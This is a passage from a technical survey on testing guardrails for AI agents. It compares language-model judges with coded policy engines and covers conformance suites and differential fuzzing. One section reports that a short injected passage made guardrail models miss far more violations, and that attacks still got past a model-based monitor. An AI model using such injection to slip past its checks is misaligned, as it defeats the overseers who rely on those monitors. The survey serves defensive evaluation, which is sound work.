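A further experiment shows why unusable replies need a separate count. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed, structured answer, 125 of its 160 replies were unusable. None of the 80 forbidden requests got through, but 58 of them failed only because the reply was unusable. Only 10 of the 80 permitted requests succeeded. The researchers then forced the output into the right format without adding any information about permissions. Every reply became usable and 71 permitted requests succeeded, while all the forbidden ones still failed.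 A test that counted only blocked forbidden requests would have given both versions the same score.

A repeat of the experiment added some randomness to the model's answers. With a simpler prompt that asked only for a decision, Qwen3.5-9B allowed 3, 0 and 14 forbidden requests in three runs on the same inputs, and 57, 41 and 71 permitted requests succeeded.

### Models against coded engines

Jing and colleagues also directly measured the disagreement between models and coded engines. They took 1,215 requests from public examples, 1,181 for OpenFGA and 34 for Cedar, and used the engines' decisions as labels. They gave three models the same policies, requests and stored data that the engines had.

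| Model | Wrong allows (of 448) | Wrong denials (of 767) | No usable answer (of 1,215) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 (0.2%) | 10 (1.3%) | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 12 (2.7%) | 174 (22.7%) | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 (58.3%) | 111 (14.5%) | 0 |

Safeguard made no mistakes on the 160 inputs from the written scenarios but wrongly denied almost a quarter of the permitted requests here, so a perfect score on one kind of policy is weak evidence of accuracy on another. In one error, Safeguard refused to let a user view an expense she had submitted, even though the policy let submitters edit their expenses and let anyone who could edit an expense view it. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly allowed only one request, letting a user view a whole folder because he owned a document inside it.

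Requiring both of these models to approve each request removed the wrong allow but blocked another 171 permitted requests. On this set of requests, the second model would be worth adding only if a wrong allow did more than 171 times as much harm as a wrong denial.

These were fairly small open models, and stronger ones may do better. The examples were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Thirty-four requests are also too few to say much about Cedar. A team whose policy is already in OpenFGA or Cedar doesn't need a model to evaluate it. The reason to use a model judge is to enforce rules that such engines cannot evaluate from the data they receive.

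### Which guarantees survive a fallible judge

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies guardrails that must decide before an irreversible action. The running example is an assistant with three rules:

- Never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount per day to one recipient.
- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

A program can enforce the transfer limit and the revocation exactly by keeping a running total and recording when the user revoked access. Ray proves that such a program can stop every violation without blocking anything legitimate, as long as its inputs are correct, each violation happens at a definite step, and the program stores enough information to recognize that step.

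The email rule depends on whether a message contains personal data, which a model has to judge. The proof still guarantees that the guardrail blocks every message the model flags if the recipient is not on the list, and that the model's mistakes can't affect messages to approved recipients. But no proof about the program can guarantee that personal data stays inside the company.

For the judged condition, a team has to trade misses against wrong denials. Let β be the share of violations that the guardrail misses. For each β there is a lowest achievable rate of wrong denials, and Ray uses a classical result from statistics to show that no threshold, vote or wrapper working from the same information can beat it. More information can lower the limit. Misses also add up over a long task. If an agent attempts H violations and each has an independent chance β of getting through, the probability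 that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ,

which is about 64 percent for β = 0.05 and H = 20.

A team can still get a statistical guarantee by collecting known violations and choosing a threshold strict enough to keep the expected miss rate below a limit. The guarantee holds on average, provided that future violations resemble the collected ones. Sometimes the only threshold that meets the limit blocks everything. At a limit of 5 percent, this was true of all 23 models that Ray tested, probably because the sample was small. The standard method can't certify a rate below 1/(n + 1) from n violations, and each half of Ray's data contained only 17 or 18, too few for a 5 percent limit. At a limit of 10 percent, one model missed 1 percent of violations and blocked 78 percent of legitimate requests.

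Attackers can influence the text that the model reads, so future violations may not resemble past ones. When Ray added one short, fixed passage to that text, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models. Such a passage would not affect the coded transfer limit.

Blocking a call can also change what the agent tries next. In one live test, a model-based guardrail cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs and blocked 78 percent of calls. When Ray compared the same tasks with and without the guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it.

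### Combining a rule with a classifier

A team may still need a model for conditions that no structured field captures. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration bank-support agent whose policy requires verified authorization before anyone reads or changes sensitive customers' data. The agent's coded check was correct but covered only deposit accounts. Developers had later added loans, brokerage and client records without connecting them to the check.

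All the services recorded the customer's sensitivity in a field called `risk_tier`, so Microsoft wrote one Rego rule that reads this field everywhere. On 72 test prompts, the rate of forbidden behavior fell from 8 percent to zero. Stronger instructions to the agent reduced it only to 6 percent.

The agent also faced people who claimed unproven authority and pressured it to comply. Their requests were otherwise well formed, and no field distinguished them from legitimate ones. Microsoft used a classifier for these requests and connected both controls through its Agent Control Specification. On 120 new cases, the classifier and a strengthened prompt each eliminated the forbidden behavior. But the agent mishandled 27 percent of legitimate cases with the classifier and 47 percent with the strengthened prompt.

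Microsoft recommends a rule when a typed property determines the answer and a classifier otherwise. This seems sensible, but Microsoft promotes the tools, and its evidence comes from synthetic tests of one demonstration agent. The 27 percent failure rate on legitimate cases would be hard to accept in a real bank, though the original agent did no better.

Ma and colleagues split each decision between a language model and fixed rules. The model fills in five fields, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments, and the rules turn those fields into a verdict. Invalid output leads to a denial. This design raised the share of requests that got the same verdict in all 20 runs from 32 to 42 percent. The gain was modest because the rules can't correct a field that the model fills in differently each time.

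Another option is to use the model only once, before deployment. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that uses a model to turn a written policy into coded rules, which then run without the model. The draft rules need checking because they can have structural defects. For example, one draft rule for "authenticate the user before any action" blocked the tools that perform the authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37 percent of the draft rules for an airline and 13 percent for a shop because of such defects. The finished rules give consistent answers, and a team can inspect them before deployment.

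### Errors and vague policies

If two implementations disagree where every reasonable reading of the policy gives the same answer, at least one of them is wrong. If reasonable readings differ, each implementation may follow a defensible one, and the policy's owner has to decide between them. A model that alternates between two defensible readings is still a problem, because users can't predict what it will allow.

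Weng and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. They treated a case as ambiguous if human labels differed between a strict and a lenient standard, and as clear otherwise. Between 18 and 43 percent of the changed verdicts were errors, since they involved clear cases and equivalent wordings. The researchers regard this range as an upper bound because some rewrites moved an exception to the front, which may change how prominent it is. Without those rewrites, the range was 15 to 34 percent.

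People also disagree about whether an agent has complied with a policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed only 65 to 74 percent of the time, and no automated evaluator did better than always answering "compliant". Because people agree so little, a low score for a model does not show how many of its answers were wrong.

The results can depend heavily on how a rule is read. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3 percent of an unguarded airline agent's changes to data violated the policy under one reading of its rule on user confirmation, but only 36.8 percent did under a more permissive reading. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that a policy is clear. In Jing and colleagues' study, two contexts remained unresolved under a strict reading because the surviving approval did not restate who had issued it, yet all eight guardrails allowed both.

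The remedy for a vague rule is to rewrite it. Google Cloud advises against words such as "reasonable" and "too expensive" and recommends hard limits, such as a $50 maximum for account credits. Once a rule is that precise and the amount has its own field, a coded engine can usually enforce it exactly. It is harder to write a numeric rule for whether a claim of authority is pressure or an honest explanation, so a policy that leaves such cases to a model should also state when to send them to a person.

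## Shared test suites with expected answers

A *conformance suite* is a shared set of inputs whose correct answers people have agreed on in advance. Every implementation has to reproduce those answers, so the suite can show which guardrail is wrong, whereas comparing two guardrails with each other can show only that they disagree.

### How a suite works

A shared test suite is based on a specification of what the policy or policy language means. Each test case pairs an input with the decision that the specification requires. The cases are in a format that any programming language can read, usually JSON, YAML or XML, so nobody has to copy tests by hand from Python into Go.

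Suppose a company lets its agents book meeting rooms. One test case might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "rooms-007",
  "policy": "Agents may book any room not labeled private. A room with no label counts as private.",
  "tests": "Second sentence of the policy",
  "requires": ["optional-fields"],
  "request": {
    "principal": "scheduling-agent",
    "action": "book",
    "resource": { "type": "room", "name": "Maple" }
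  },
  "expected": { "decision": "deny", "error": false }
}
```

The room has no label, like the file that policy engines disagreed about. Here the policy specifies the answer, and the test checks that each implementation follows it. Two similar cases would label the room "open" and "private". The suite needs the "open" case, where the answer is "allow", because a guardrail that denied everything would pass the other two.

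Each implementation also needs a *driver*, a short program that loads the policy, converts the request to the implementation's format, runs the guardrail and compares the result with the expected one. The driver has to distinguish errors from denials. If the booking guardrail crashes on the missing label and the driver counts the crash as "deny", the test passes for the wrong reason, and a runtime that lets calls proceed after a crash would still let the agent book the room.

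A driver is also a kind of adapter, and it may translate requests better than the production adapter does. The suite then tests a path that no real request takes. Running some of the tests through the production adapter avoids this.

Finally, the suite needs a rule for features that an implementation doesn't support, which is why tests have a "requires" field. The driver can skip tests that need those features, but it should report how many it skipped. If an implementation skips 40 of 400 tests and passes the other 360, its pass rate is 100 percent of the tests it ran but 90 percent of the suite. A buyer who sees only the first figure might assume that the implementation can run every policy.

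### Established suites

No comparably established suite exists for agent guardrails, but several older ones cover components that guardrails use.

| Suite | What one test contains | Possible expected answers | Unsupported features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XACML | Policy, request and response | Permit, Deny, NotApplicable, Indeterminate | Separate group of optional tests |
| Rego | Query, policy, data and input | A result or an error | Each engine's developers keep their own list |
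| Common Expression Language | Expression and values for its variables | A value or an error | The driver skips named tests |
| JSON Schema | Schema and documents to check against it | Valid or invalid | Separate folder of optional tests |
| AuthZEN | Request to a decision service | True or false | Separate tests for separate parts of the interface |

**XACML** is an XML-based language for access rules, maintained by the standards body OASIS. Anderson (2002) describes an early version of its test suite in *XACML 1.1 Committee Specification Conformance Tests*. An engine passes a test if its result is semantically equivalent to the expected response, so it doesn't have to use XML internally. The mandatory tests include 21 on looking up attributes and 53 on matching rules to requests.

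Some of the 21 deal with missing data. In XACML, a policy's author can mark an attribute as required. If a required attribute is missing, the engine returns an "Indeterminate" error. If the attribute isn't marked as required, the engine treats it as empty. The suite tests both settings in each of the two places where a rule can refer to an attribute. XACML therefore has an explicit setting for something that in other languages depends on the engine.

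In 2008 the developer Oleg Gryb wrote to the standard's mailing list that the suite had led him to fix "a great many bugs" in his own engine (OASIS, *XACML 2.0 Conformance Tests Questions*). He also questioned five of the tests. One expected "Permit" although the request did not contain the user's role, so he thought the rule should not apply. A reply in the OASIS archive pointed him to a separate file of special instructions. The test covers an attribute that is missing from the request but that the engine can fetch from elsewhere. Gryb's confusion is a good reason to put everything a test needs in the test record itself.

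**Rego** has a suite too, which Open Policy Agent (OPA) publishes in its source code. OPA provides a Go package that loads the cases, but the cases are YAML files that other engines can read. A case can also specify OPA's strict error handling.

At least two engines written in other languages run these tests. Regorus, a Rego engine written in Rust and callable from several other languages, passes the test suite of OPA version 1.2.0 except for a few built-in functions, according to the documentation of *regorus 0.9.1*. Microsoft's rego-cpp is written in C++. On Lib.rs, a catalog of Rust packages, its developers report that they have verified compliance with the OPA suite, but that they don't support every built-in function and that users should treat the software as experimental. Both claims of compliance therefore exclude some built-in functions, which can also differ between hosts of compiled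 Rego policies. A team should check its own policies against the list of missing functions before switching engines.

The expected answers come from the project that also develops OPA, the main engine, so it isn't always clear whether a test reflects the language's definition or just what OPA does. The driver in *regorus 0.2.5* treats one test specially, which involves paths through a graph with a loop. According to a code comment, which links to two reports in OPA's issue tracker, OPA's behavior there "is not well-defined".

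**The Common Expression Language** (CEL) is a small language from Google for conditions such as "the file is smaller than 10 MB". Kubernetes uses it in admission policies. Its test suite is useful on errors in particular. Suppose a rule allows a team lunch if the cost per person is under $20 and at least one person is coming:

```
cost / people < 20 && people > 0
```

If nobody is coming, the left side of the rule divides by zero. Python and many other languages evaluate that side first and stop with an error. In CEL, "false" combined with an error gives "false" in either order, so the rule doesn't allow the lunch. The suite includes cases with the error on each side, and a direct translation of CEL's "and" into Python's would fail when the error is on the left.

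JSON Schema is a language for describing what a JSON document may contain. The Model Context Protocol uses it to describe tool inputs, so a client and a server may check the same tool call with different validators. The JSON Schema Test Suite contains schemas with small documents, each marked as valid or invalid.

Two validators can pass every mandatory test and still disagree. A schema can give a field the format "email", but in recent versions of the standard a validator may treat that as a comment and accept any text. The suite keeps its format tests in an optional folder. A guardrail that relies on the format to reject malformed addresses may work with one conforming validator and let them through with another.

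A tool called Bowtie runs the suite on validators in many languages and publishes the results. Each validator runs in its own container behind a small driver, which exchanges JSON messages with Bowtie. The protocol has only four commands: start, choose a version of the standard, run a test and stop. Bowtie counts failed, errored and skipped tests separately, which avoids the ambiguity in pass rates described above. Users can also submit their own schema and document and see every validator's result.

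### Testing the interface instead of the policy

AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, has standardized how an enforcement point communicates with a policy engine. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and optional context as JSON, and the engine returns a decision of true or false. This could spare developers from writing a new connection for every engine.

Since 2024, the group has held public interoperability tests in which vendors connect their products to the same demonstration applications. The first application was a to-do list. Its policy, for example, lets editors delete their own tasks and administrators delete anyone's. The organizers publish requests with the expected decisions, and a program sends the requests to each vendor's service.

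Each vendor writes the policy in its own language, so a pass shows that the product can process the standard messages and that somebody translated one small policy correctly. It is weak evidence of how the product would handle a missing label or a conflict between rules. An earlier XACML demonstration, held at the RSA Conference in 2008 with companies including IBM, Oracle and Cisco, tested more of the engine. JBoss' *OASIS XACML v2.0 Interoperability at RSA Conference 2008* lists shared policies as well as requests for the event. The participants could share policies because they all used the same policy language.

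AuthZEN's true-or-false decision is also too narrow for agent guardrails, because a policy that sends some requests to a person needs a third answer. An engine can put that answer in the optional context of its reply, but then the developers of the engine and the enforcement point also have to agree on how to interpret it.

### AARM: requirements for agent guardrails

AARM is probably the closest thing to a conformance standard for agents. Errico (2026) published the specification in February in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*. In April, the compliance company Vanta donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, where a working group now develops it (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*).

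AARM has two levels. *Core* consists of six mandatory requirements, and *Extended* adds three recommended ones: measuring how far the agent has drifted from the user's request, exporting logs to security tools, and giving the agent only the permissions it needs for each action. A product may claim partial conformance, but only one that meets all six mandatory requirements may call itself "AARM-compliant". They are:

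1. **Interception.** The system can block an action before it has any effect, and it has no mode that skips the policy check when something fails.
2. **Context.** It keeps track of earlier actions in the session and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read.
3. **Evaluation.** It judges actions against both fixed rules and the user's apparent intent.
4. **Decisions.** It supports five: allow, deny, modify the action, ask a person, and defer until more information is available.
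5. **Receipts.** It signs a record of every action, including the context, the decision and the outcome.
6. **Identity.** It links each action to the user, the service account, the agent and the session.

Some of the details would remove real differences between guardrails. The system must treat data of unknown sensitivity as belonging to the most sensitive category. It must defer an action if a rule refers to session context that isn't there yet or if two policies of equal priority conflict, and a deferred action that times out must not go ahead. Engines that follow these rules could no longer skip a prohibition just because the session lacks a field.

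AARM leaves other details open. It doesn't prescribe a policy language, and a system may use a confidence score to decide when to defer, with a threshold set for each deployment. Two compliant products could therefore load the same English policy and make different decisions on the same request. Errico's stated aim is to define what such a system must do and let vendors decide how, which is reasonable for a product category but doesn't make the products interchangeable.

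### A test and a claim of compliance

Errico describes a check for every requirement. To check interception, a tester sets up a policy that denies an action, submits a matching action, and verifies that the action doesn't run and that the system produces a receipt. Two testers could run this behavioral test differently, because each chooses the policy, the action and the route by which the agent takes it. A tester who sends one shell command to Codex could record a pass without trying a file edit or a web search.

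The wording of the requirement also varies. The web version of AARM's *Conformance Requirements* requires the system to intercept every action an agent initiates. The paper's check uses one matching action, so it cannot establish this. Establishing it would require listing every route to an action in a given runtime and testing each one.

The February specification described a certification program for vendors as a future idea. By August, Airia (2026) had announced that its gateway for AI agents had achieved AARM conformance, which it described as independently verified. Independent verification is stronger evidence than a vendor's own claim, but only a behavioral test can show a customer whether Airia's gateway and another compliant product would make the same decisions. The customer needs the test's policies, requests and results for named versions, preferably in a form they can rerun.

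Anderson describes the XACML test suite as an aid to implementers, not a full test of conformance, and notes that OASIS has no certification program.

### What the suites leave out

A suite covers only behavior that somebody thought to specify and test. In *An automated model-based test oracle for access control systems*, Bertolino, Daoudagh and colleagues (2018) took 98 tests from the XACML 2.0 suite, each with its own policy and a single request. Their tool mapped the possible paths through each policy and generated 372 requests to cover them. Most of the increase was in tests of target matching, which went from 53 requests to 254. The extra requests did not necessarily expose bugs, but a single request per policy could not have covered all the paths they followed.

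Test suites can have especially few tests of malformed input. When the first XACML tests appeared in 2002, their editor wrote in a message in the OASIS archive that all the files parsed correctly except two that were meant to fail. *XACML Version 3.0 Conformance Tests (draft)* (Anderson, Hada and colleagues, 2014) records that the conversion from XACML 1 to 2.0 accidentally "fixed" the deliberate errors in two tests of invalid syntax, and that a later version restored them. Until then, an engine could have passed those two tests without having to handle invalid syntax.

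A test file that stores requests as JSON objects can't reliably include one with a duplicate field, because the driver's own parser will drop one of the two values before the guardrail sees them. Leaving such requests untested is a serious gap for a guardrail, and the JSON format makes it easy to miss. These tests have to store the request as raw text or bytes.

Tests also go out of date, and XACML's have needed repeated work to keep up with the language. OASIS said that an early draft of the 2.0 suite had mostly been converted automatically and had not yet been tried on any 2.0 engine. Thorpe (2012) translated the old tests again in *XACML 2.0 Conformance Tests in XACML 3.0 format*, but labeled the result as not being a 3.0 conformance suite, since old tests in new syntax don't cover new features. In 2014 AT&T's research group submitted a version with tests for those features, which Dragosh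 announced in *3.0 XACML Conformance Test Submission for Review*. The group had run its tests against one implementation. The draft *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, from OASIS, merges two of the language's basic constructs, so the tests will need converting again.

Agent runtimes change much faster than XACML. A suite built from recorded Codex events would have kept passing after Codex began to report file edits under a different tool name, because the recordings would still contain the old name. Regorus's result likewise covers OPA 1.2.0 but not later changes to OPA. Any reported pass should always include the versions of the suite, the engine and the runtime.

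### Who is right when two engines disagree

Expected answers can themselves be wrong. The editor of the 2002 tests warned that some listed "Deny" or "NotApplicable" where the correct result was an error, and promised to fix these as implementers reported them. A tempting alternative is to drop expected answers and accept whatever result most implementations return.

Li, Hwang and Xie (2008) proposed this in *Multiple-implementation testing for XACML implementations*. As Bertolino and colleagues describe it, a program sends one request to several XACML engines and takes the most common decision as correct. This requires much less human effort than working out each answer by hand, and it works for any request a program can generate. Ten years later, Bertolino and colleagues used a vote among three engines to check their own tool, which computes the expected decision from a model of the policy.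 The tool agreed with the majority on every request. It had also matched all 98 expected answers in the official suite. However, they had left out tests whose answer was an error in the attribute group, and engines tend to differ on errors.

A vote works well if the engines make independent mistakes. Suppose each of three engines wrongly allows or denies a request with probability e. The majority is then wrong with probability

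3e² − 2e³,

or about 3 in 10,000 for e = 0.01. If two of the engines share the code that contains the mistake, they always vote together, and the majority is wrong with probability e, or 1 in 100. This isn't a remote possibility. Two of the three engines in the 2018 study were Sun's and Balana, and Balana grew out of Sun's code.

A vote can also reject the only correct guardrail. If two guardrails allow a booking for the unlabeled room and one denies it, the vote yields "allow", even though the policy treats unlabeled rooms as private. Only an expected answer derived from the policy can show that the two are wrong. This is the main reason to maintain a suite despite its gaps.

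It also makes the gaps easier to tolerate, because a team can turn each disagreement it discovers, by whatever method, into a permanent test. Microsoft's *regorus 0.1.1* includes a script that reruns every group of OPA tests that the engine has already passed, so a developer finds out quickly if a change breaks one. Under the XACML 3.0 draft, a test contributed from outside stays marked as experimental until a review period has passed, several implementers have run it successfully and nobody has objected. This protects the suite from one person's misreading, though a security team that finds an unsafe disagreement will want its own test in place the same day.

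Zhou's system blocked a write to a protected folder in Claude Code but allowed the same write in Codex. A team could add one test for this action that uses each runtime's own event as input and expects "deny" for both. The test would fail for Codex until someone changed the adapter to read paths in patches, and would then catch any later change that broke the fix.

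## Differential testing and fuzzing

*Differential testing* can find cases that a conformance suite leaves out. A team gives the same input to several implementations and investigates any difference in their outputs. Teams often combine this with *fuzzing*, which means testing with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Nobody has to work out the right decisions in advance, because any disagreement points to an error or an unclear policy, and a person has to examine only the inputs on which the implementations disagree.

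The best evidence comes from web browsers. A website can send a security policy with its pages, which the browser has to enforce. Chrome, Firefox and Safari each interpret the same policy with a separately developed engine, much as guardrails written in different languages interpret the same company rules.

### The procedure

Rautenstrauch, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Head(er)s Up! Detecting Security Header Inconsistencies in Browsers*, tested 16 security *headers*, short instructions that a website sends with a page. One of them, X-Frame-Options, controls whether other sites may display the page inside their own. Sites use it against clickjacking, in which an attacker lays an invisible copy of, say, a bank's page over a harmless-looking button, so that a user who clicks the button really clicks on the bank's page. The researchers worked in seven steps:

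1. Generate inputs. They collected header values from standards, existing tests and real websites, and altered them by changing capitals, moving spaces, swapping punctuation and so on. This produced 177,146 tests.
2. Run every test in every browser. A test page recorded what happened, such as whether the framed page loaded, without any expected answer.
3. Repeat. Each browser ran each test at least five times, and the researchers kept the most common outcome.
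4. Compare the outcomes. Across 16 browser configurations, 5,606 tests (3.16 percent) had more than one.
5. Group the differences by cause. The researchers sorted the tests by which browsers had produced which outcome, examined samples from each group, and arrived at 42 causes.
6. Decide which browser is wrong, mainly by reading the standards.
7. Report the bugs. Of the 42 causes, 31 were new, and they led to 36 reports.

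The X-Frame-Options value SAMEORIGIN allows only pages from the same site to frame a page. When a test changed the value to SAME ORIGIN, Firefox still refused to display the page inside another site, but the other browsers displayed it. Tests with a space in the middle of other values fell into the same group. Under the standard, browsers should strip spaces only at the beginning and end of a value, so SAME ORIGIN is invalid and has no effect. Firefox was removing all spaces, and its developers fixed this after the report.

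Firefox broke the standard here but was also the browser that protected the user. A developer could make this typo, test the page in Firefox and see it working, while most visitors used browsers that ignored the header. At least two sites had this typo on their landing pages. The fix removes such sites' accidental protection in Firefox, but developers can now notice the mistake in any browser.

Repeating the tests and keeping the most common result removes the effect of accidents such as a slow page load. Only 0.07 percent of the results varied between runs, mostly because of random caching in Firefox. But keeping the most common result can hide a real fault in a guardrail that uses a language model. If such a guardrail wrongly allows a forbidden request in one run out of five on average, the most common result of five runs will be "deny" about 94 percent of the time.

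Deciding which behavior is wrong takes the most judgment. In one case Chrome broke a standard, but the developer who received the report was also an author of that standard and preferred Chrome's behavior, so the standard changed. Other standards were unclear, and the researchers reported the gaps to the standards' editors. Some of these questions had been open for more than five years. The researchers classed 11 of the 42 causes as mainly security problems, three as privacy problems and 28, including the stray space, as compatibility problems.

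### Disagreement instead of an answer key

An *oracle* is a source of correct answers for a test. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because a person then has to judge whether each output is correct. At one minute per browser test, judging all 177,146 would take about 2,950 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. Judging only the 5,606 with differing outcomes would take 93 hours. Grouping saves even more time. Rautenstrauch and colleagues needed only a couple of hours to trace the groups from their first round to their causes.

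Differential testing is much older than these browser studies. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) described it as a trade of computer time for human effort. McKeeman's team at Digital Equipment Corporation gave the same generated programs to several C compilers. If one compiler's version of a program printed something different, the team had a possible bug.

Much of the work went into writing good inputs. A compiler rejects random characters almost immediately, so they test only its first few steps. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of input quality, from random characters through grammatically correct programs to ones that resemble real software, and the better inputs reached deeper parts of the compiler. Similarly, testing a guardrail's rules would require well-formed requests, because random text would mostly test its JSON parser.

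The C standard also leaves some choices to the compiler, so two compilers can differ without either being wrong. McKeeman's team filtered out some of these differences automatically. When outputs differed, they reran the test program with extra checks for operations whose result the standard leaves open, and discarded the test if a check failed. They also cut each remaining program down to the shortest version that still showed a possible bug, because developers are more willing to investigate short programs.

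Even so, developers often complained that nobody would write such programs. The computer scientist Tony Hoare told the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman concluded that the method suits software with few known bugs. Testing a half-finished guardrail this way would produce thousands of reports about rules its developers already know are missing.

### Frankencerts

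In *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014) applied differential testing to a security decision with two main outcomes, accept or reject. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a software library on the user's side must check it. If the library accepts a false certificate, an attacker can impersonate the server.

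Random text almost never forms a readable certificate, and real certificates rarely have unusual features. Frankencerts avoid both problems because they are made by recombining and altering parts of real certificates. A test of eight libraries used 8,127,600 frankencerts, built from 243,246 certificates collected from the internet, and found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement with 15 underlying causes.

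A bug in the GnuTLS library made it trust certain certificates from strangers that it should have trusted only if they were already installed on the user's machine. None of the real certificates in the collection triggered the bug, so replaying all of them would not have revealed it, but an attacker could have made a certificate that triggered it. A team that tests its guardrails only on requests from its logs can likewise miss bugs that an attacker could trigger.

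The researchers also compared the reasons for rejection. When a certificate had expired and was also not signed by a trusted authority, some software warned only that it had expired. Users often click past that warning because certificates usually expire through an administrator's carelessness. Similarly, two guardrails can both send a request to a person for review but report different reasons, and the reviewer may approve the request if shown the milder one.

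### DiffCSP

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a set of browser rules that a site uses mainly to control which scripts may run on its pages. If an attacker inserts a script into a page, the browser should block it. *DiffCSP* (Wi, Nguyen et al., 2023) generated 1,006 policies by combining CSP's settings, including a few mistakes that site owners might make, such as unexpected capital letters. It also generated 25,880 small pages that cover the known ways of embedding a script. By comparison, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had 98 test pages for this part of CSP.

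The pages and policies make about 26 million combinations. Each script contacted a test server if it ran, so the researchers could observe the effect directly instead of relying on what the browser reported. (Zhou checked files on the disk for the same reason.) The researchers tested three desktop and five mobile browsers and found 7.5 million disagreements.

To group the results, the researchers used a *decision tree*, a series of questions about the input that separates the cases with disagreements from the rest. One question might be whether the policy contains a particular setting. The full tree had 61,479 paths that ended in a disagreement. Limiting each path to ten questions reduced this to 525 paths for desktop browsers and 581 for mobile ones, which still covered 95 and 92 percent of the disagreements, respectively. Two researchers then spent two days examining the paths, usually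 by checking one example per path. Eighty-one paths were false alarms because the browser had timed out before reaching the script.

The researchers found 37 bugs, of which 29 affected security. Twenty-seven of those let an attacker run a script that the policy should have blocked. Eighteen of the 29 security bugs appeared when a policy combined several settings, so testing each setting separately would probably have missed them. By publication, browser developers had fixed 23 of the 37 bugs, 12 of them at least partly because of the researchers' reports.

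Three bugs came from gaps in the CSP specification. In one case, the specification let a site approve a script by listing its hash but didn't say whether to include a standard prefix when calculating the hash. Chromium and Safari included the prefix and Firefox didn't, so the same policy could approve a script in one browser and block it in another, even though each browser's developers had interpreted the specification reasonably. This bug did not threaten security, but a site's owner would have found it hard to explain.

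In three of the cases with a clear specification, only one of the three desktop engines followed it, so a majority vote would have marked the correct engine as wrong.

### How browsers drifted in eleven months

Rautenstrauch and colleagues first tested browsers from early 2024. In January 2025 they ran the same tests on newer versions of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Brave. The table shows how many tests gave different outcomes in each pair of desktop browsers. It leaves out two groups of tests with unstable results.

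| Pair | Early 2024 | January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox | 2,921 | 2,571 | −12% |
| Chrome and Safari | 2,648 | 3,812 | +44% |
| Firefox and Safari | 2,636 | 3,214 | +22% |

Chrome and Firefox moved closer together, largely because their developers fixed bugs from the first round, while Safari moved away from both. Between Safari's two versions, the outcomes of 1,799 tests changed. Some of these changes were fixes, but most came from new ways of handling malformed headers. For example, Safari began to reject some responses completely, where earlier versions had ignored only the faulty line. Both rounds used the same tests, so these changes are semantic drift.

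The percentages overstate the number of new problems, because one change to a parser can affect hundreds of similar tests. The researchers traced the new differences to four additional causes. Three were in Safari, including a timing bug in the code that enforces encrypted connections.

The fourth cause was an old bug. All three engines wrongly tolerated a rare whitespace character in X-Frame-Options, so the first round showed no disagreement. When Firefox's developers fixed the bug with stray spaces, Firefox also began to treat this character correctly, and its disagreement with Chrome and Safari exposed the error.

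The researchers could analyze a new browser version in about 30 minutes, fast enough to do for every release, because they compared it with the browser's previous version instead of starting again.

Browser developers share a large conformance suite, web-platform-tests, which has several thousand tests but missed many of these differences. It had no tests for the header that makes browsers use encrypted connections, because browsers remember that instruction and the suite's maintainers feared it would affect later tests. All three engines violated the standard for this header, and Chrome's engineers rewrote their parser for it. Rautenstrauch and colleagues could not add their tests to the suite as they were because each test there needs an expected result. After agreeing on those results with the browser developers, they turned many of their findings into ordinary tests.

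### Three readers of one Python format

Implementations can also behave differently within a single programming language. Python comes with three programs that read pickle, its format for stored objects. Two load the objects, and the third only lists a file's instructions. Loading an untrusted pickle file is dangerous because the file can run any code its author chose. People still use the format to share AI models, so hosting sites scan the files with tools that rely on the listing program. If that program and a loading program read a file differently, the scanner may miss malicious code.

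The format has no official specification, which makes it hard to write a conformance suite. *PickleFuzzer* instead compares the three programs in a loop with three phases:

1. It generates a well-formed file of up to 20 random instructions and picks random reading options.
2. Each program reads the file in an identical environment. If the file asks to import other code, the fuzzer substitutes a harmless stand-in.
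3. The fuzzer checks whether some programs reported an error and others did not. For the two loading programs, it also compares what they stored in memory.

The fuzzer ignores error types because Python's developers have never made them consistent, so comparing them would produce too many false alarms.

In one week the fuzzer generated more than 42 million files for which the programs produced different error results, and about 1,500 for which they stored different data. All of these were caused by 13 distinct discrepancies, which the fuzzer found within the first six minutes. A separate 12-hour run with larger inputs found one more. Four of the 14 could let a malicious file past a scanner.

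An experienced researcher who had not seen these results also read the code of the three programs for about 60 hours. The researcher found 14 discrepancies too, but only ten were the same, so the two methods found 18 together. If they had worked independently, a standard estimate of the total would be

14 × 14 / 10 ≈ 20,

which would leave about two undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because a discrepancy that is easy for a fuzzer to find is often easy for a person to find as well.

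The fuzzer succeeded early and then found nothing new for a week, which suggests that its generator had stopped producing new kinds of tests, not that the programs agreed on everything else. DiffCSP, by contrast, found half of its security bugs in the first 21 percent of its tests but needed 91 percent of the tests to find 90 percent of the bugs. The number of tests, or the time since the last discovery, is therefore a poor guide to how many disagreements remain.

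Without a specification, it was often unclear which program should change. Python's maintainers had released six fixes by the time the paper appeared, and they decided that some of the other differences weren't worth the extra checks.

### Missing inputs and intended differences

Every test generator omits some inputs. *PickleFuzzer* produces only well-formed files, so it can miss differences in how implementations handle malformed ones. Rautenstrauch and colleagues included malformed headers, but only in an older version of HTTP, because they knew of no server that would send malformed responses in the newer versions.

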